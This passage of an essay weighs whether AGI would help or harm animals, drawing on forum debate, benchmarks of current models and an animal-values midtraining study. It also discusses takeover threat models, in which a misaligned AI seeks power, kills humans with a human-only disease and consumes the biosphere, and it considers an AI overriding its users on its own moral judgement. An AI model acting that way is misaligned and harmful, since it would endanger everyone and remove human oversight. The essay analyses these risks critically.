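The most common argument for disagreeing was that industrialisation made people richer and healthier but also made factory farming possible, and many voters saw no reason for AGI to be different. Elif Özdemir argued that, from an animal's point of view, humanity already looks like an unaligned superintelligence, because people have become far more capable without becoming much kinder to animals. AI safety researchers don't assume that a more capable AI will be good for people, and Özdemir thinks they should be just as doubtful about its effect on animals.

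Erich Grunewald accepts the history but is more hopeful. He thinks attitudes to animals have improved, but that cheap factory farming has done more harm than the better attitudes have done good. Like Bollard, he sees more room for improvement in the alternatives than in meat from animals, so at some point people would give up very little by acting on their concern.

Another voter argued that once intelligence costs almost nothing, what people ultimately want will matter more than what they can afford, and more people want animals to do well than want them to suffer. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok late to the debate* adds that even 1% of extreme abundance would be plenty for animals.

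But greater wealth may not be enough to make people treat animals well. Hannah McKay pointed out in the *AGI & Animals Symposium* that rich societies became more concerned about animals while industrialising animal farming.

The historical argument is also limited because earlier machines had no influence on what people valued, whereas an AGI might advise people about ethics or make decisions for them. Peter Wildeford worried most that developers would align AGI by having it imitate the human values of 2025. The fate of animals would then depend on how human morality changed afterwards.

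### Whose wishes would the AI follow?

The AI might be what researchers call "corrigible", meaning that it does what its operators tell it and lets them change its goals. It would treat animals as well as its operators wanted, but if their values improved, its behaviour would too.

Another approach is to give the AI values of its own. A developer writes a document, often called a constitution, that describes how the AI should think and behave, and trains the AI to follow it. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient*, likens current constitutions to a list of virtues and argues that nobody knows how an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would make decisions when the virtues conflict. It could probably avoid the conflict between people's taste for meat and animals' interest in not suffering by inventing cheap synthetic meat. If wild animals suffer, it would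 have more trouble reconciling their interests with the wishes of people who want nature left alone.

A third proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and resolved their contradictions, then act on whatever those wishes had in common. Ten years ago Dickens expected researchers to solve alignment roughly this way, and he was fairly confident that the result would include concern for all sentient beings. Most people already think that needless suffering is bad, and this belief would cover chickens if they applied it consistently.

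CEV might still disappoint animal advocates, because it starts only from human wishes, and thoughtful people might keep disagreeing about animals even after long reflection. One commenter feared that an AI acting on idealised values would replace humans and animals with beings that produce more welfare from the same resources. Dickens replied that such an AI would give up only a vanishingly small share of the universe by leaving the Earth alone, and that moral uncertainty would be reason enough to do so. Nobody knows how to build CEV, and Dickens says today's main research programmes have nothing to do with it.

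Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, would trust corrigible AI more in the long run than AI with fixed values. He thinks our current values are probably wrong and wants time to improve them. Alistair Stewart, another participant in the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, objected that whoever controls an obedient AGI might never allow that improvement. He has the impression that people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, care more about animals than most people do. If so, animals might do better under values that Anthropic chose than under orders from whoever was in charge.

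### Where the estimates come from

Dickens estimates a 70% chance that an aligned superintelligence would be good for animals. He divides the future into five possibilities and gives a personal guess for each.

| What happens | Chance | Chance that the aligned AI is good for animals |
|---|---|---|
| Today's alignment techniques, or extensions of them, turn out to work | 15% | 50% |
| AI progress is slow, which leaves time for a deeper solution | 15% | 80% |
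| Humanity decides not to build superintelligence for now, which also leaves time | 15% | 80% |
| Nothing dramatic happens, or his whole picture is wrong | 15% | Not counted |
| Misaligned AI kills everyone | 40% | Not counted |

Only the first three rows lead to an aligned superintelligence, and they add up to 45%. A "deeper solution" means something like CEV. The calculation is

(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) ÷ 45% = 70%

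The 30% combines the two futures with time for a deeper solution, and dividing by 45% restricts the answer to futures in which alignment succeeds. Without that division, the result is 31.5%, the chance, based on Dickens's guesses, that the world gets an aligned superintelligence *and* it is good for animals.

The result is a weighted average of 80% and 50%, so changing the chances of the different futures can't move it outside that range. For instance, Dickens assumes that researchers would find a deeper solution whenever they had time. If they found one in only half of those cases and failed to align AI at all in the other half, the answer would fall only to 65%. The figures in the last column matter more, but they rest on little evidence. Dickens chose even odds for today's techniques because he had no idea which outcome was more likely.

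He also thinks the techniques most likely to work are the ones most likely to be good for animals, which suggests that AI will be either good for both humans and animals or bad for both. But most researchers are working on the other techniques, and if those unexpectedly succeed, the result could well be good for humans and bad for animals.

Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies wild animal welfare, puts the probability at about 30%. He lowered it from 50% because most of the considerations he found were discouraging. He thinks that if AGI goes well for humans, it will most likely be because developers aligned it with something close to the values of an average person today. Those values allow factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. In his view, an alignment method that captures them accurately would therefore produce an AI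 fairly indifferent to animals, even though everyone would call it a success.

Liedholm also guesses that the sooner AGI comes, the worse it will be for animals. If it came within about five years and went well for humans, he expects it would do so only narrowly. People would have had little time to think about animals or improve their values.

Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate who now describes himself as an alignment campaigner, put the chance at 70% in Tremlett's thread. He is hopeful because an AI that learned general principles such as fairness and compassion might apply them to animals without being told to, and because the AI safety advocates he has met care deeply about animal suffering. But many intelligent, ethical people have never extended their compassion to animals, and an AI trained on their writing could learn the same habit. He thinks a 30% chance of disaster is far too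 high to ignore. If AGI also has only a 70% chance of going well for humans, the chance that it goes well for both humans and animals is 49%.

Kankyoku and Liedholm differ more in their estimates than in their recommendations, since both want people to work on animals' place in AI values. Their estimates also depend on what "well" means. Liedholm counts AGI as good for humans if they end up at least as well off as now, which includes many mediocre futures. His standard for animals is higher, requiring their good experiences to outweigh the bad ones by a clearly better ratio than today's. Lee Wall, who took part in the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, wouldn't count a future as good for humans if it locked in present values or gave a few people all the power. That definition excludes many of the futures that would be bad for animals, so it raises the probability that an AGI that is good for humans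 is also good for animals, even if the forecast of what will happen is the same.

Dickens's formula would give Liedholm's 30% if, for example, the 80% were lowered to 35% and the 50% to 20%. Neither writer has evidence that could rule out the other's figures. Jim Buhler concluded that such judgements are probably no better than chance.

### Could today's values become permanent?

Value lock-in could happen in several steps. A developer trains an AGI on the values of its time. Companies and governments come to depend on it, and it helps train its successors, which learn the same values. Later generations may come to care more about animals, but by then the system may be too powerful or too deeply embedded for them to change. Liedholm points out that locking in values would by definition stop people from extending moral concern to more kinds of being. Özdemir suggests that trillions of animals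 might have been spared if the industrial revolution had begun in a society that cared about them.

The effect depends on which values become fixed. Lee Wall doubts that anything as specific as a state law against cultivated meat would last. Wall puts the chance that factory farming will no longer exist a century after AGI at over 85%, because the best way to make food is unlikely to involve a suffering animal. Broader intuitions seem more likely to survive, such as the belief that humans matter more because they are cleverer, or that people should leave nature as it is. Leaving nature as it is could be very bad for wild animals if their lives contain more suffering than happiness.

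Lock-in is also worse if values would otherwise have improved. Tristan Katz, who gave the debate statement a 20% chance of being true, expects people to care more and more about animals if AGI doesn't interfere, so he thinks freezing today's values would be very bad. Freezing them would harm wild animals much less if concern for those animals is going to fade anyway.

Even if nothing becomes permanent, people may use AI to protect beliefs they cherish. The hope that concern for animals will grow depends on people letting a wiser AI change their minds. But *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* points out that people attached to traditional farming might just find an AI that agrees with them. They could also ask it to help them pass their values on to their children and write them into law.

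Technology may make this easier. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* describes a future in which everyone can pick an AI that suits their values. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, typically match the leading private models after about eight months and cost far less to use. If that continues, one company's decision to make its AI care about animals would matter less, because people who disliked it could switch. Attitudes could still change, though, because advocates can use AI too.

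*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* predicts that users will complain if AI lectures them about animals, and that companies may respond by training it to be indifferent to animals. The essay argues that this could damage the AI's other values too, because models often draw broad lessons from narrow training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 90 statements that fit Hitler's biography, such as moving to Munich at 24 and owning a German Shepherd, and it began to act like him. A model trained to dismiss animals might similarly learn to follow popular opinion in everything. This is speculative, but researchers could test it on current models.

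### What developers' principles say about animals

Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. In an earlier review of materials for about 70 university courses on AI or computing ethics, none discussed AI's impact on animals, although one covered wildlife preservation.

Since the review of guidelines, Anthropic has added animals to the constitution it uses for Claude. The document lists "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among many unranked values that Claude should weigh when deciding how to respond. Dickens finds this muddled and guesses that an AI following the constitution would not ban factory farming against its users' wishes. He isn't sure it should, because an AI willing to act so drastically on its own moral judgement could cause a catastrophe if that judgement were slightly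 wrong.

Vague wording about animal welfare may have advantages. Liedholm describes an argument by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, that a model given rigid rules may learn the wrong lesson from following them where they obviously do harm. An example would be a rule against helping to plan any meal that isn't vegan, which would also annoy a lot of users. He therefore prefers an open-ended reference to animal welfare.

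It is unclear whether the new line changed Claude's behaviour. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored best in a test of concern for animals, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored worst, and credits the constitution. Kankyoku at first drew the same conclusion from his own tests but later withdrew it. He now thinks it more likely that Claude leads its rivals because Anthropic teaches its models general values, while most other companies aim for an obedient tool.

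### How current models treat animals

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) measured it in language models. On a psychological questionnaire, most models scored as slightly less speciesist than the average person. But when they had to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs, they favoured humans much more strongly than people did, and consistently saved one human over many animals. Most also did not judge speciesist statements to be wrong. More capable models did no better, which the paper treats as weak evidence against the idea that aligning AI with human interests will automatically help animals.

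*Road to AnimalHarmBench* (Kaņepājs and Li, 2025) describes the first standard test of whether a model's answers risk harming animals. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, the test combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 question templates, and three other AI models judged the answers. Some questions hinted at harming the animal, some at helping it, and others at neither.

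The developers later rebuilt the test to measure how well a model reasons about animals, as Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* explains. In May 2026 they renamed it Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), according to *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA*.

A model can reason well about animals and still ignore them when it acts. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* had ten models book outings for customers, and some of the options harmed animals. Choosing at random would have avoided harm 65% of the time. Under neutral instructions, none of the models beat that rate, though they could explain what was wrong with bullfighting when asked.

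In an earlier version by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group, six models chose a harmless outing between 31% and 45% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 32% of the time, although it was the best model on CompassionBench. When researchers added an instruction to consider animal welfare, the Claude models improved by 47 to 49 percentage points, according to the *TAC Evaluation Report*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved by 25 points.

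So these models can take animals into account but usually don't unless someone tells them to. An AI that mainly tries to please its user would behave the same way. If AGI resembles these models, it would usually consider animals only if people remembered to ask.

### Can training make a model care?

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach concern for animals directly. Developers train a language model first on a very large collection of text (pretraining) and later on examples of good answers to questions (instruction tuning). Midtraining is an extra stage between the two that trains the model on more documents.

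The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 3,000 documents that another AI had written in the style of institutional reports. The documents described concern for sentient beings as something that competent organisations and helpful AI systems naturally have, but never told the model to care about animals. For comparison, they trained a second copy on questions about animals with compassionate answers.

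They tested both copies with ANIMA, which then had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, research and city planning. An AI judge passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply. These include whether the answer identifies large-scale harm to animals that the question didn't mention, and whether it avoids showing moral concern for things that can't feel. Refusing to answer scores badly. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals, to see whether the effect would last.

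| Ordinary training examples added afterwards | Score after animal documents | Score after animal questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better at first, but the advantage had almost disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary examples. Companies train on far more examples than that, although they could also use more documents. On this evidence, a developer who wanted a model to care about animals would have to reinforce that concern throughout training. Advocates who publish pro-animal text in the hope that future models will be trained on it can't count on a lasting effect.

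ANIMA probably measures skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals, because the second copy gained 11 points from training unrelated to animals. The first copy learned from about 27 times as much text, which could explain part of its lead. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents and judged the answers, so it may have given higher scores to answers in its own style. Documents from two other AI models produced lower scores. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that nobody has checked whether human experts agree with the judge, and that the results may not hold for larger models.

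More encouragingly, training on the animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. The effect persisted after further training, and the researchers found no significant change in tests of power-seeking or resistance to misuse. Teaching concern for animals may therefore support concern for humans, at least in a small model.

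### Does separate work on animals add much?

Most alignment research would also help animal advocates. In a reply to a commenter in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, Dickens (2026) separates the problem of how to point a superintelligence at any goal without a catastrophe from the problem of which goal to choose. He says almost all alignment researchers work on the first problem. If they solve it, making the AI care about animals would be technically easy, but many people might not want it to.

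His model compares a dollar spent on aligning AI to animals with a dollar spent on alignment in general. The first dollar is useful only if someone solves general alignment, which the model gives a 12% chance, and if the aligned AI wouldn't have been good for animals anyway, which has a 30% chance. Against this, he guesses that the animal problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve, and that early work on it attracts between 1 and 10 times its own value in total effort. These ranges average roughly 12 and 4, so

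0.12 × 0.30 × 12 × 4 ≈ 1.7

A dollar spent on the animal problem therefore produces about 1.7 times as much progress as a dollar spent on general alignment. When Dickens counts only benefits to animals and allows for the chance that general alignment helps them by default, the ratio rises to 2.7. Its 90% interval runs from 0.34 to 7.9, so either kind of work could be better. If early work attracts no further effort, general alignment does 1.5 times as much good for animals in the model.

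The answer also depends heavily on the disputed probability. If an aligned AI has only Liedholm's 30% chance of being good for animals, the first ratio rises to about 4 and the second to at least 13. The largest uncertainty is how bad the bad outcome would be. Dickens assumes it is only 1 to 10% as bad as the good outcome is good, but he says 100 times or more would also be reasonable if AI spread wild animal suffering across the universe. At 100 times, the average effect of aligned AI on animals would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 100 = −29.3, so general alignment work would be expected to harm them.

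Xia (2025) makes a similar point with a different argument in *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, a 5% chance of creating a utopia for everyone, and a 90% chance of leading to a future that is fairly good for humans but bad for animals. Someone concerned about animals should then focus on the 90%, unless catastrophe would be more than 18 times worse or much easier to prevent. Conventional AI safety work pays little attention to such futures because humans would be all right in them.

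Efforts to make AI treat animals well could also backfire. Kankyoku takes seriously the worry that lobbying AI companies on behalf of animals would encourage every other interest group to do the same, and that animals would lose that contest. Liedholm fears that an AI that only added up welfare could treat the death of all humans as a minor loss if it helped vast numbers of tiny sea creatures. He also thinks an AI aligned to idealised values would be harder to build safely than an obedient one, so advocates who insist on those values might increase the risk to everyone.

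The modest versions of this work avoid most of these dangers. Mentioning animals in an AI's constitution, or testing whether an AI booking agent avoids bullfights, takes little effort and doesn't require the AI to put animals above people. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* recommends looking for the smallest and most general set of values that would make the future reliably good for animals, and leaving more specific decisions to the AI.

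## Would animals be better or worse off if AGI ended all life?

Dickens puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at 40%. If it did, factory farming would almost certainly end too. Whether that would count in AGI's favour depends on which other beings died, what replaced them, and whether the lives lost were good or bad.

### What "extinction" could mean

People often use the word for three quite different outcomes.

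| Outcome | Farmed animals | Wild animals | New sentient beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans die out | Nearly all die within weeks | Carry on, probably in larger numbers | Only those that evolve |
| All life on Earth ends | None | None | None, unless life starts again |
| An AI replaces humans and creates or uses sentient beings | Probably none | May or may not survive | Possibly far more than live on Earth now |

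If humans died out but other animals survived, farms would soon lose the power that runs barn fans and feeders, and most of the 10 billion meat chickens would die within days. If each bird spent four days in the worst state it can experience, those days would be as bad as 16 days of normal farming, on the earlier invented assumption that an ordinary day is a quarter as bad. Some pigs, cattle and sheep would go wild, but nobody would breed more chickens for the barns.

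If humans vanished, wild animals would gain a great deal of land, since farms take up nearly half of the world's habitable area. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* describes suffering as part of how wild populations regulate themselves, and that cycle would continue without humans. Even the death of every animal might not end suffering for good. Simon Knutsson (2019) points out in *The world destruction argument* that beings able to suffer could evolve again.

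An AI might also create sentient beings itself. Knutsson cites Brian Tomasik, who thinks AGI is the only known technology highly likely to kill every human. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, also thinks extinction by AGI is more likely than other kinds of extinction to leave vastly more sentient beings in our place, because an AI might expand into space for resources and create minds along the way.

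### How a misaligned AI could destroy the biosphere

An AI could kill all animals without hating them. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the argument that developers will build AIs to be very good at achieving goals, so the AIs will gain power and may then direct the future in ways that conflict with human welfare. Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and getting them can use up the sunlight, land and water that living things depend on. For example, solar panels covering a continent would shade out its plants, and the animals there would starve.

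Heat alone could be enough. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's fusion plants and computers released a tenth as much heat as the Sun provides, the planet would warm by about 6 or 7°C, and melting ice and extra water vapour would then warm it further. Energy use would reach that level after little more than nine doublings.

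An AI that killed people only to stop them from interfering might use a disease that infects only humans, which would leave other animals alive at first. It might then do most of its building in space, where there is far more energy. Dickens argued, about an AI with idealised values, that leaving the Earth alone would mean giving up only a tiny share of the universe. But an AI with no concern for living things would have no reason to give up even that, and the Earth's resources would be the closest ones when it was starting out.

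*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also lists objections. It is unclear that AIs will have goals that are bad for humans, or that greater competence will overcome every other kind of power. The argument also seems to apply to corporations, so anyone who makes it has to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk too.

### Does saving humanity help animals?

Jim Buhler, who thought judgements about AGI and animals were probably no better than chance, argues that we have no good reason for the natural assumption that preventing human extinction is also good for other animals.

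He first argues that without humans in power there would be hardly any animal farming, because an AI that took over would have little reason to continue it. Saving humanity therefore keeps farms running for at least a while. Even if people abolished them a century later, animals would have spent a hundred years on farms that an AI takeover would have closed. If those lives are bad overall, saving humanity harms farmed animals, and it can help animals as a whole only if it benefits wild animals enough to outweigh that harm.

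Buhler considers several ways humanity's survival might benefit animals. People could fill other planets with happy animals, but he knows of nobody who expects this, and he thinks benevolent settlers would create humans or digital minds instead. Saving humanity could also save wildlife from the same catastrophe, though this benefits wild animals only if existing is good for them. People could also deliberately reduce suffering in nature, but he doubts that enough people will ever want to, and large interventions could backfire.

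The most popular idea is that people unintentionally reduce the number of wild animals, and that this is good because wild animals' lives are bad. Bentham's Bulldog is about 65% confident in this view. Buhler replies that 65% is no more reasonable than 37%, a figure that would reverse the conclusion. Wild animal populations have fallen in the past, but AGI could change so much that this trend may not continue.

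He claims only that nobody has shown human extinction would be bad for animals, not that it would be good for them, and he thinks we should probably suspend judgement. This is what he meant by voting 0% on the EA Forum's debate statement. In his view, people could still try to prevent extinction for the sake of humans while admitting that animals might be worse off as a result, or they could combine it with work for animals, though it would be hard to know how much of that work was enough. He also counts future digital minds as humans, which sets aside the possibility that a surviving humanity would mistreat them.

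Buhler's claim about farms depends on farmed animals having bad lives. Knutsson quotes the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who rated the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7 respectively, pigs −2 and −5, and beef cattle 6 and 2. They disagreed sharply about meat chickens, which Norwood rated 3 and Shields rated −8. Shields gave fish −7. Buhler's assumption is reasonable, given how many chickens and fish there are, but these ratings are personal judgements.

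A common reply to Buhler is that extinction is final, whereas people who survive can discover and correct their mistakes. In a comment, Buhler answered that this chance helps only if people eventually use it well enough to make the universe better overall, which is the point in dispute. He would rather help animals we can clearly help soon, although he admits he doesn't know the long-run effects of that either. His answer is good, but the same uncertainty also weakens the claim that extinction would help animals.

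### How many wild animals are there?

By rough estimates, there are a million billion (10¹⁵) wild mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. There may be about 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. Farms hold roughly half a trillion animals at any time, including fish, shrimp and insects. Wild vertebrates therefore outnumber all farmed animals by about 2,000 to one, and wild arthropods outnumber them by 20 million to one.

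Arthropods may not be able to suffer, but they dominate the total even if each one counts for very little. Suppose a typical arthropod has 10,000 neurons (an invented figure) and we weight animals by neuron count. Wild arthropods together would then count for about 45,000 times as much as the world's meat chickens, or 450 times as much if there is only a 1% chance that arthropods feel anything.

Buhler points out that the number of wild animals matters less than how many of them people would help, and by how much. Even a kind and capable humanity would probably help only a fraction, whereas an AI takeover would end farming completely. But if people improved the lives of just one wild vertebrate in 2,000 by as much as the average farmed animal suffers, they would offset all the suffering on farms. If they accidentally harmed as many wild animals by the same amount, they would double the harm.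 The effect on wild animals therefore probably determines whether saving humanity helps animals overall, and nobody can predict that effect. This uncertainty supports Buhler's agnosticism better than the point about farms does.

If all life on Earth ended, every wild animal would die and no more would be born. Whether this would be good or bad for animal welfare would depend mostly on whether the average wild animal's life is worth living.

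### Are wild animals' lives mostly bad?

The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that suffering in nature is much more widespread than people think, because so many animals die young. In a stable population, each pair of parents has, on average, two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair of fish hatches 2,000 young, about 1,998 die early, many from hunger, disease or predators.

Counting deaths can exaggerate the problem, though, because an animal that dies young has little time to suffer. Suppose the 1,998 fish each suffer for an hour, and the two survivors each live for two years, about 35,000 hours between them. If those hours are mildly good on average, the early deaths outweigh them only if an hour of dying is more than 17 times as bad as an hour of adult life is good. That is quite possible for an animal that starves or is eaten, but many of the young may die before they can feel anything.

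The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a mathematical argument in 1995. He assumed that evolution uses enjoyment to reward behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, and suffering to discourage behaviour that doesn't. Both must cost the animal something, such as energy or attention, or evolution would have made them unlimited. In his model, evolution produces as much feeling as it can on a fixed budget:

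maximise f(C₁) + f(C₂), where C₁ + n × C₂ = M

Here C₁ is the cost of a successful animal's enjoyment, C₂ is the cost of an unsuccessful animal's suffering, n is the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds, and M is the budget. The function f converts cost into intensity. Ng assumed that f is similar for enjoyment and suffering, and that each extra unit of cost adds less intensity than the one before.

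When failure is common, suffering uses a lot of resources in total because so many animals experience it. Evolution therefore makes each failing animal suffer less than each successful animal enjoys itself, but failing animals outnumber successful ones. Ng concluded that total suffering must exceed total enjoyment.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in this proof. At the best division of the budget, the last unit spent on suffering must add *n* times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment. Writing f′ for the feeling added by one more unit of cost, this means

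f′(C₂) = n × f′(C₁)

Total suffering, n × f(C₂), is then greater than enjoyment, f(C₁), only if

f(C₂) × f′(C₂) > f(C₁) × f′(C₁)

This is guaranteed if the *square* of f flattens out, but Ng assumed only that f itself flattens out. To see how much the difference matters, suppose that 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds, and that every doubling of the cost raises the intensity of a feeling by the same percentage.

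| Rise in intensity when the cost doubles | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 41% | 1 |
| 59% | 0.01 |

All three cases fit Ng's assumptions but give opposite answers. Nobody has measured this relationship in any animal, so the model no longer supports either side. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, only as an illustration, and found that a higher failure rate could raise or lower average welfare, depending on the species.

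The correction doesn't show that nature contains more enjoyment than suffering. In a talk about the paper, Groff said that it doesn't affect the simpler argument about early deaths, and that its main lesson may be to pause before taking any radical action based on the belief that nature is mostly suffering.

Some people have since inferred that if a painful death is nearly unavoidable, evolution will have made it hurt less. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, accepts that this could be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for pain that teaches them to protect their limbs. But it is doubtful for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, yet a survivor may live another 50 to 80 years and needs pain to keep it from injury. Turtles won't evolve to feel pain only after the dangerous early stage is over. Hunger can't fade with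 repetition either, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

Gloor adds that an animal with arthritis or parasites can suffer for a long time and still reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would probably neglect to eat or breed. This is a good reason to expect chronic pain to be more common than chronic joy, but we can't infer from it whether animals' total suffering exceeds their total happiness.

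The philosopher Heather Browning, who has worked with Walter Veit on animal welfare, is more optimistic. *Is Wild Animal Welfare Mostly Positive or Negative?* (2025), NYU's announcement of a panel with Horta, summarises her case that animals may have a baseline "joy of living", that they have many opportunities for good experiences, and that some of their bad experiences may be milder than people assume. According to Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts*, Browning and Veit's arguments that animals might have good lives show that more evidence is needed.

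Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, want researchers to study wild animals as they already study captive ones. Gloor also thinks looking closely at individual animals would tell us more than abstract models do. Buhler doubts this, because even after recording everything a fox does, an observer must still judge whether its life is good on balance.

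Browning's case seems strongest for long-lived mammals and birds, which have years to enjoy themselves, and Horta's for small animals that have thousands of young. The small animals dominate the total, but their sentience is the most doubtful, so neither side can be confident about the sum.

### Would a painless end be good?

Even if we knew how much wild animals enjoy and suffer, we would still have to decide whether enjoyment can make up for suffering. Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should minimise suffering and that happiness has no weight against it. On this view, an empty world is at least as good as any other because it contains no suffering.

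In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart criticized the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal to aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty to use the weapon. On this theory, he wrote, the ruler would be "the saviour of mankind, and for that matter of the animals too". Smart argued that this duty makes the theory absurd.

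Smart thought that using the weapon would obviously be wicked, and that ordinary utilitarians could explain why by pointing to the happiness it would destroy. Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, have a similar problem. Suppose someone could kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with machines that had a slightly higher total of happiness minus suffering. Ordinary utilitarianism says this would be right, even if the machines also suffered more than we do. Barnett's claim that an AI civilisation might be worth as much as ours relies on the same way of adding up welfare.

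Knutsson thinks killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. We put down an animal in agony, but most people would be horrified if someone killed a healthy animal to make room for a happier one. Defenders of theories that could justify either kind of killing can say that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice, or that people do the most good by following rules against killing. But neither reply makes killing everyone wrong in a hypothetical case where it does have the best results.

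If his comparison succeeds, Smart's example is no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, but someone could still reject both. Knutsson goes further and denies that any experience is better than neutral. When he calls an experience pleasant, he means that it has less discomfort than usual. Most people would say they have felt real joy, and he accepts that the disagreement may come down to basic judgements that neither side can prove.

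Other philosophers have tried to keep the special concern for suffering without the duty to destroy. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism by basing it on needs instead of pleasure and pain. On another view, happiness has some weight, but no amount of it can make up for the worst suffering. This view could still favour an empty world, because animals starve and burn to death every day.

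In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar reaches a bleak conclusion by arguing instead that pleasure and pain are not symmetrical when we compare existing with never existing.

| | Someone exists | They never exist |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good that it is absent |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad that it is absent |

Benatar argues that never existing avoids something bad and has no downside, so coming into existence is always a harm, for animals as well as people. He says this asymmetry explains why we are glad nobody is suffering on an uninhabited island, but don't feel sorry for the happy people who might have lived there.

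One objection is that Benatar treats absent pain and absent pleasure inconsistently. If missing out on pleasure isn't bad when nobody exists to miss it, it is hard to see why avoiding pain is good when nobody exists to benefit. If both are neutral, a mostly happy life is no worse than none. The asymmetry also implies that never living is better than a wonderful life containing one pinprick. Benatar accepts this, but many readers take it as a sign that he is wrong.

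Benatar distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing. He wants people to stop having children, but he doesn't recommend killing anyone, because he thinks death usually harms those already alive. On his view, an AI that killed all life would spare countless future animals the harm of being born, but it would harm those it killed.

### Why few people should welcome it

Someone can believe that a dead planet would contain less suffering and still think it wrong to bring one about. Killing 8 billion people who want to live would violate their rights on almost any theory of rights, including Regan's. An accidental extinction wouldn't be murder, but people who knowingly raised the risk of it would share responsibility. Also, even if the average life is bad, millions of animals and billions of people may have lives well worth living, and only views such as negative utilitarianism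 give no weight to the loss of those lives.

If only humans died out, wild animals would lose the one species that might deliberately help them. Governments already drop vaccine baits that have nearly eliminated rabies among foxes in western Europe, and contraception could prevent some animals from being born only to starve. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) argues that people can intervene cautiously even though ecosystems are hard to predict. These methods would reach only a tiny fraction of wild animals today. But without people, animals could go on starving and being eaten for hundreds of millions of years.

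A surviving humanity could also make things worse. Horta and Rozas, in *Animals and Longtermism*, warn that indifference to animals could lead people to exploit them more harshly and help spread wild animal suffering. To see how these possibilities compare, count the end of all life as zero, and suppose that a good future would contain G units of welfare and a bad one would contain B units of suffering. Survival is then better for animals on average if

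chance of a good future > B ÷ (G + B)

If the good future is as good as the bad one is bad, survival is better for animals only if the chance of the good future is above 50%. That threshold falls to about 9% if the good future is ten times as good as the bad one is bad, and rises to about 91% if the bad future is ten times as bad as the good one is good. Liedholm's estimate of 30% would favour survival only where the threshold is 9%.

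But an AI that killed everyone might not leave an empty world. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* warns that people might build digital versions of factory farms. A misaligned AI could do the same if minds that suffer were useful to it, and there might be nobody left to object. This should worry negative utilitarians most. Knutsson argues that the risk of enormously increasing suffering gives them a reason not to try to end life with AGI.

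Extinction would also be irreversible, and we are very unsure how good or bad animals' lives are and how to weigh happiness against suffering. Gloor argues that even people convinced that nature contains more suffering than happiness should avoid drastic steps such as campaigning to destroy rainforests, because they can't predict the side effects or undo the damage, and shouldn't act alone on such a question. Irreversibility is a strong reason not to gamble on extinction for animals' sake, even though, as Buhler points out, it doesn't prove that survival would be better for them. We could never correct the mistake if wild lives turned out to be good, or if the AI went on to create more suffering than it ended.

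## When would delay help animals more than it costs them?

Even if AGI were no threat to life, delaying it would leave animals on farms for longer, but a later AGI might be more likely to end farming. A short calculation shows how much more likely it would have to be for the delay to help animals overall.

### The break-even point

Suppose that factory farming causes an amount of suffering S each year, and that AGI has a probability p of ending it on arrival. If AGI doesn't end it, farming lasts for H years, counted from the date AGI would arrive without a delay. The suffering to expect without a delay is
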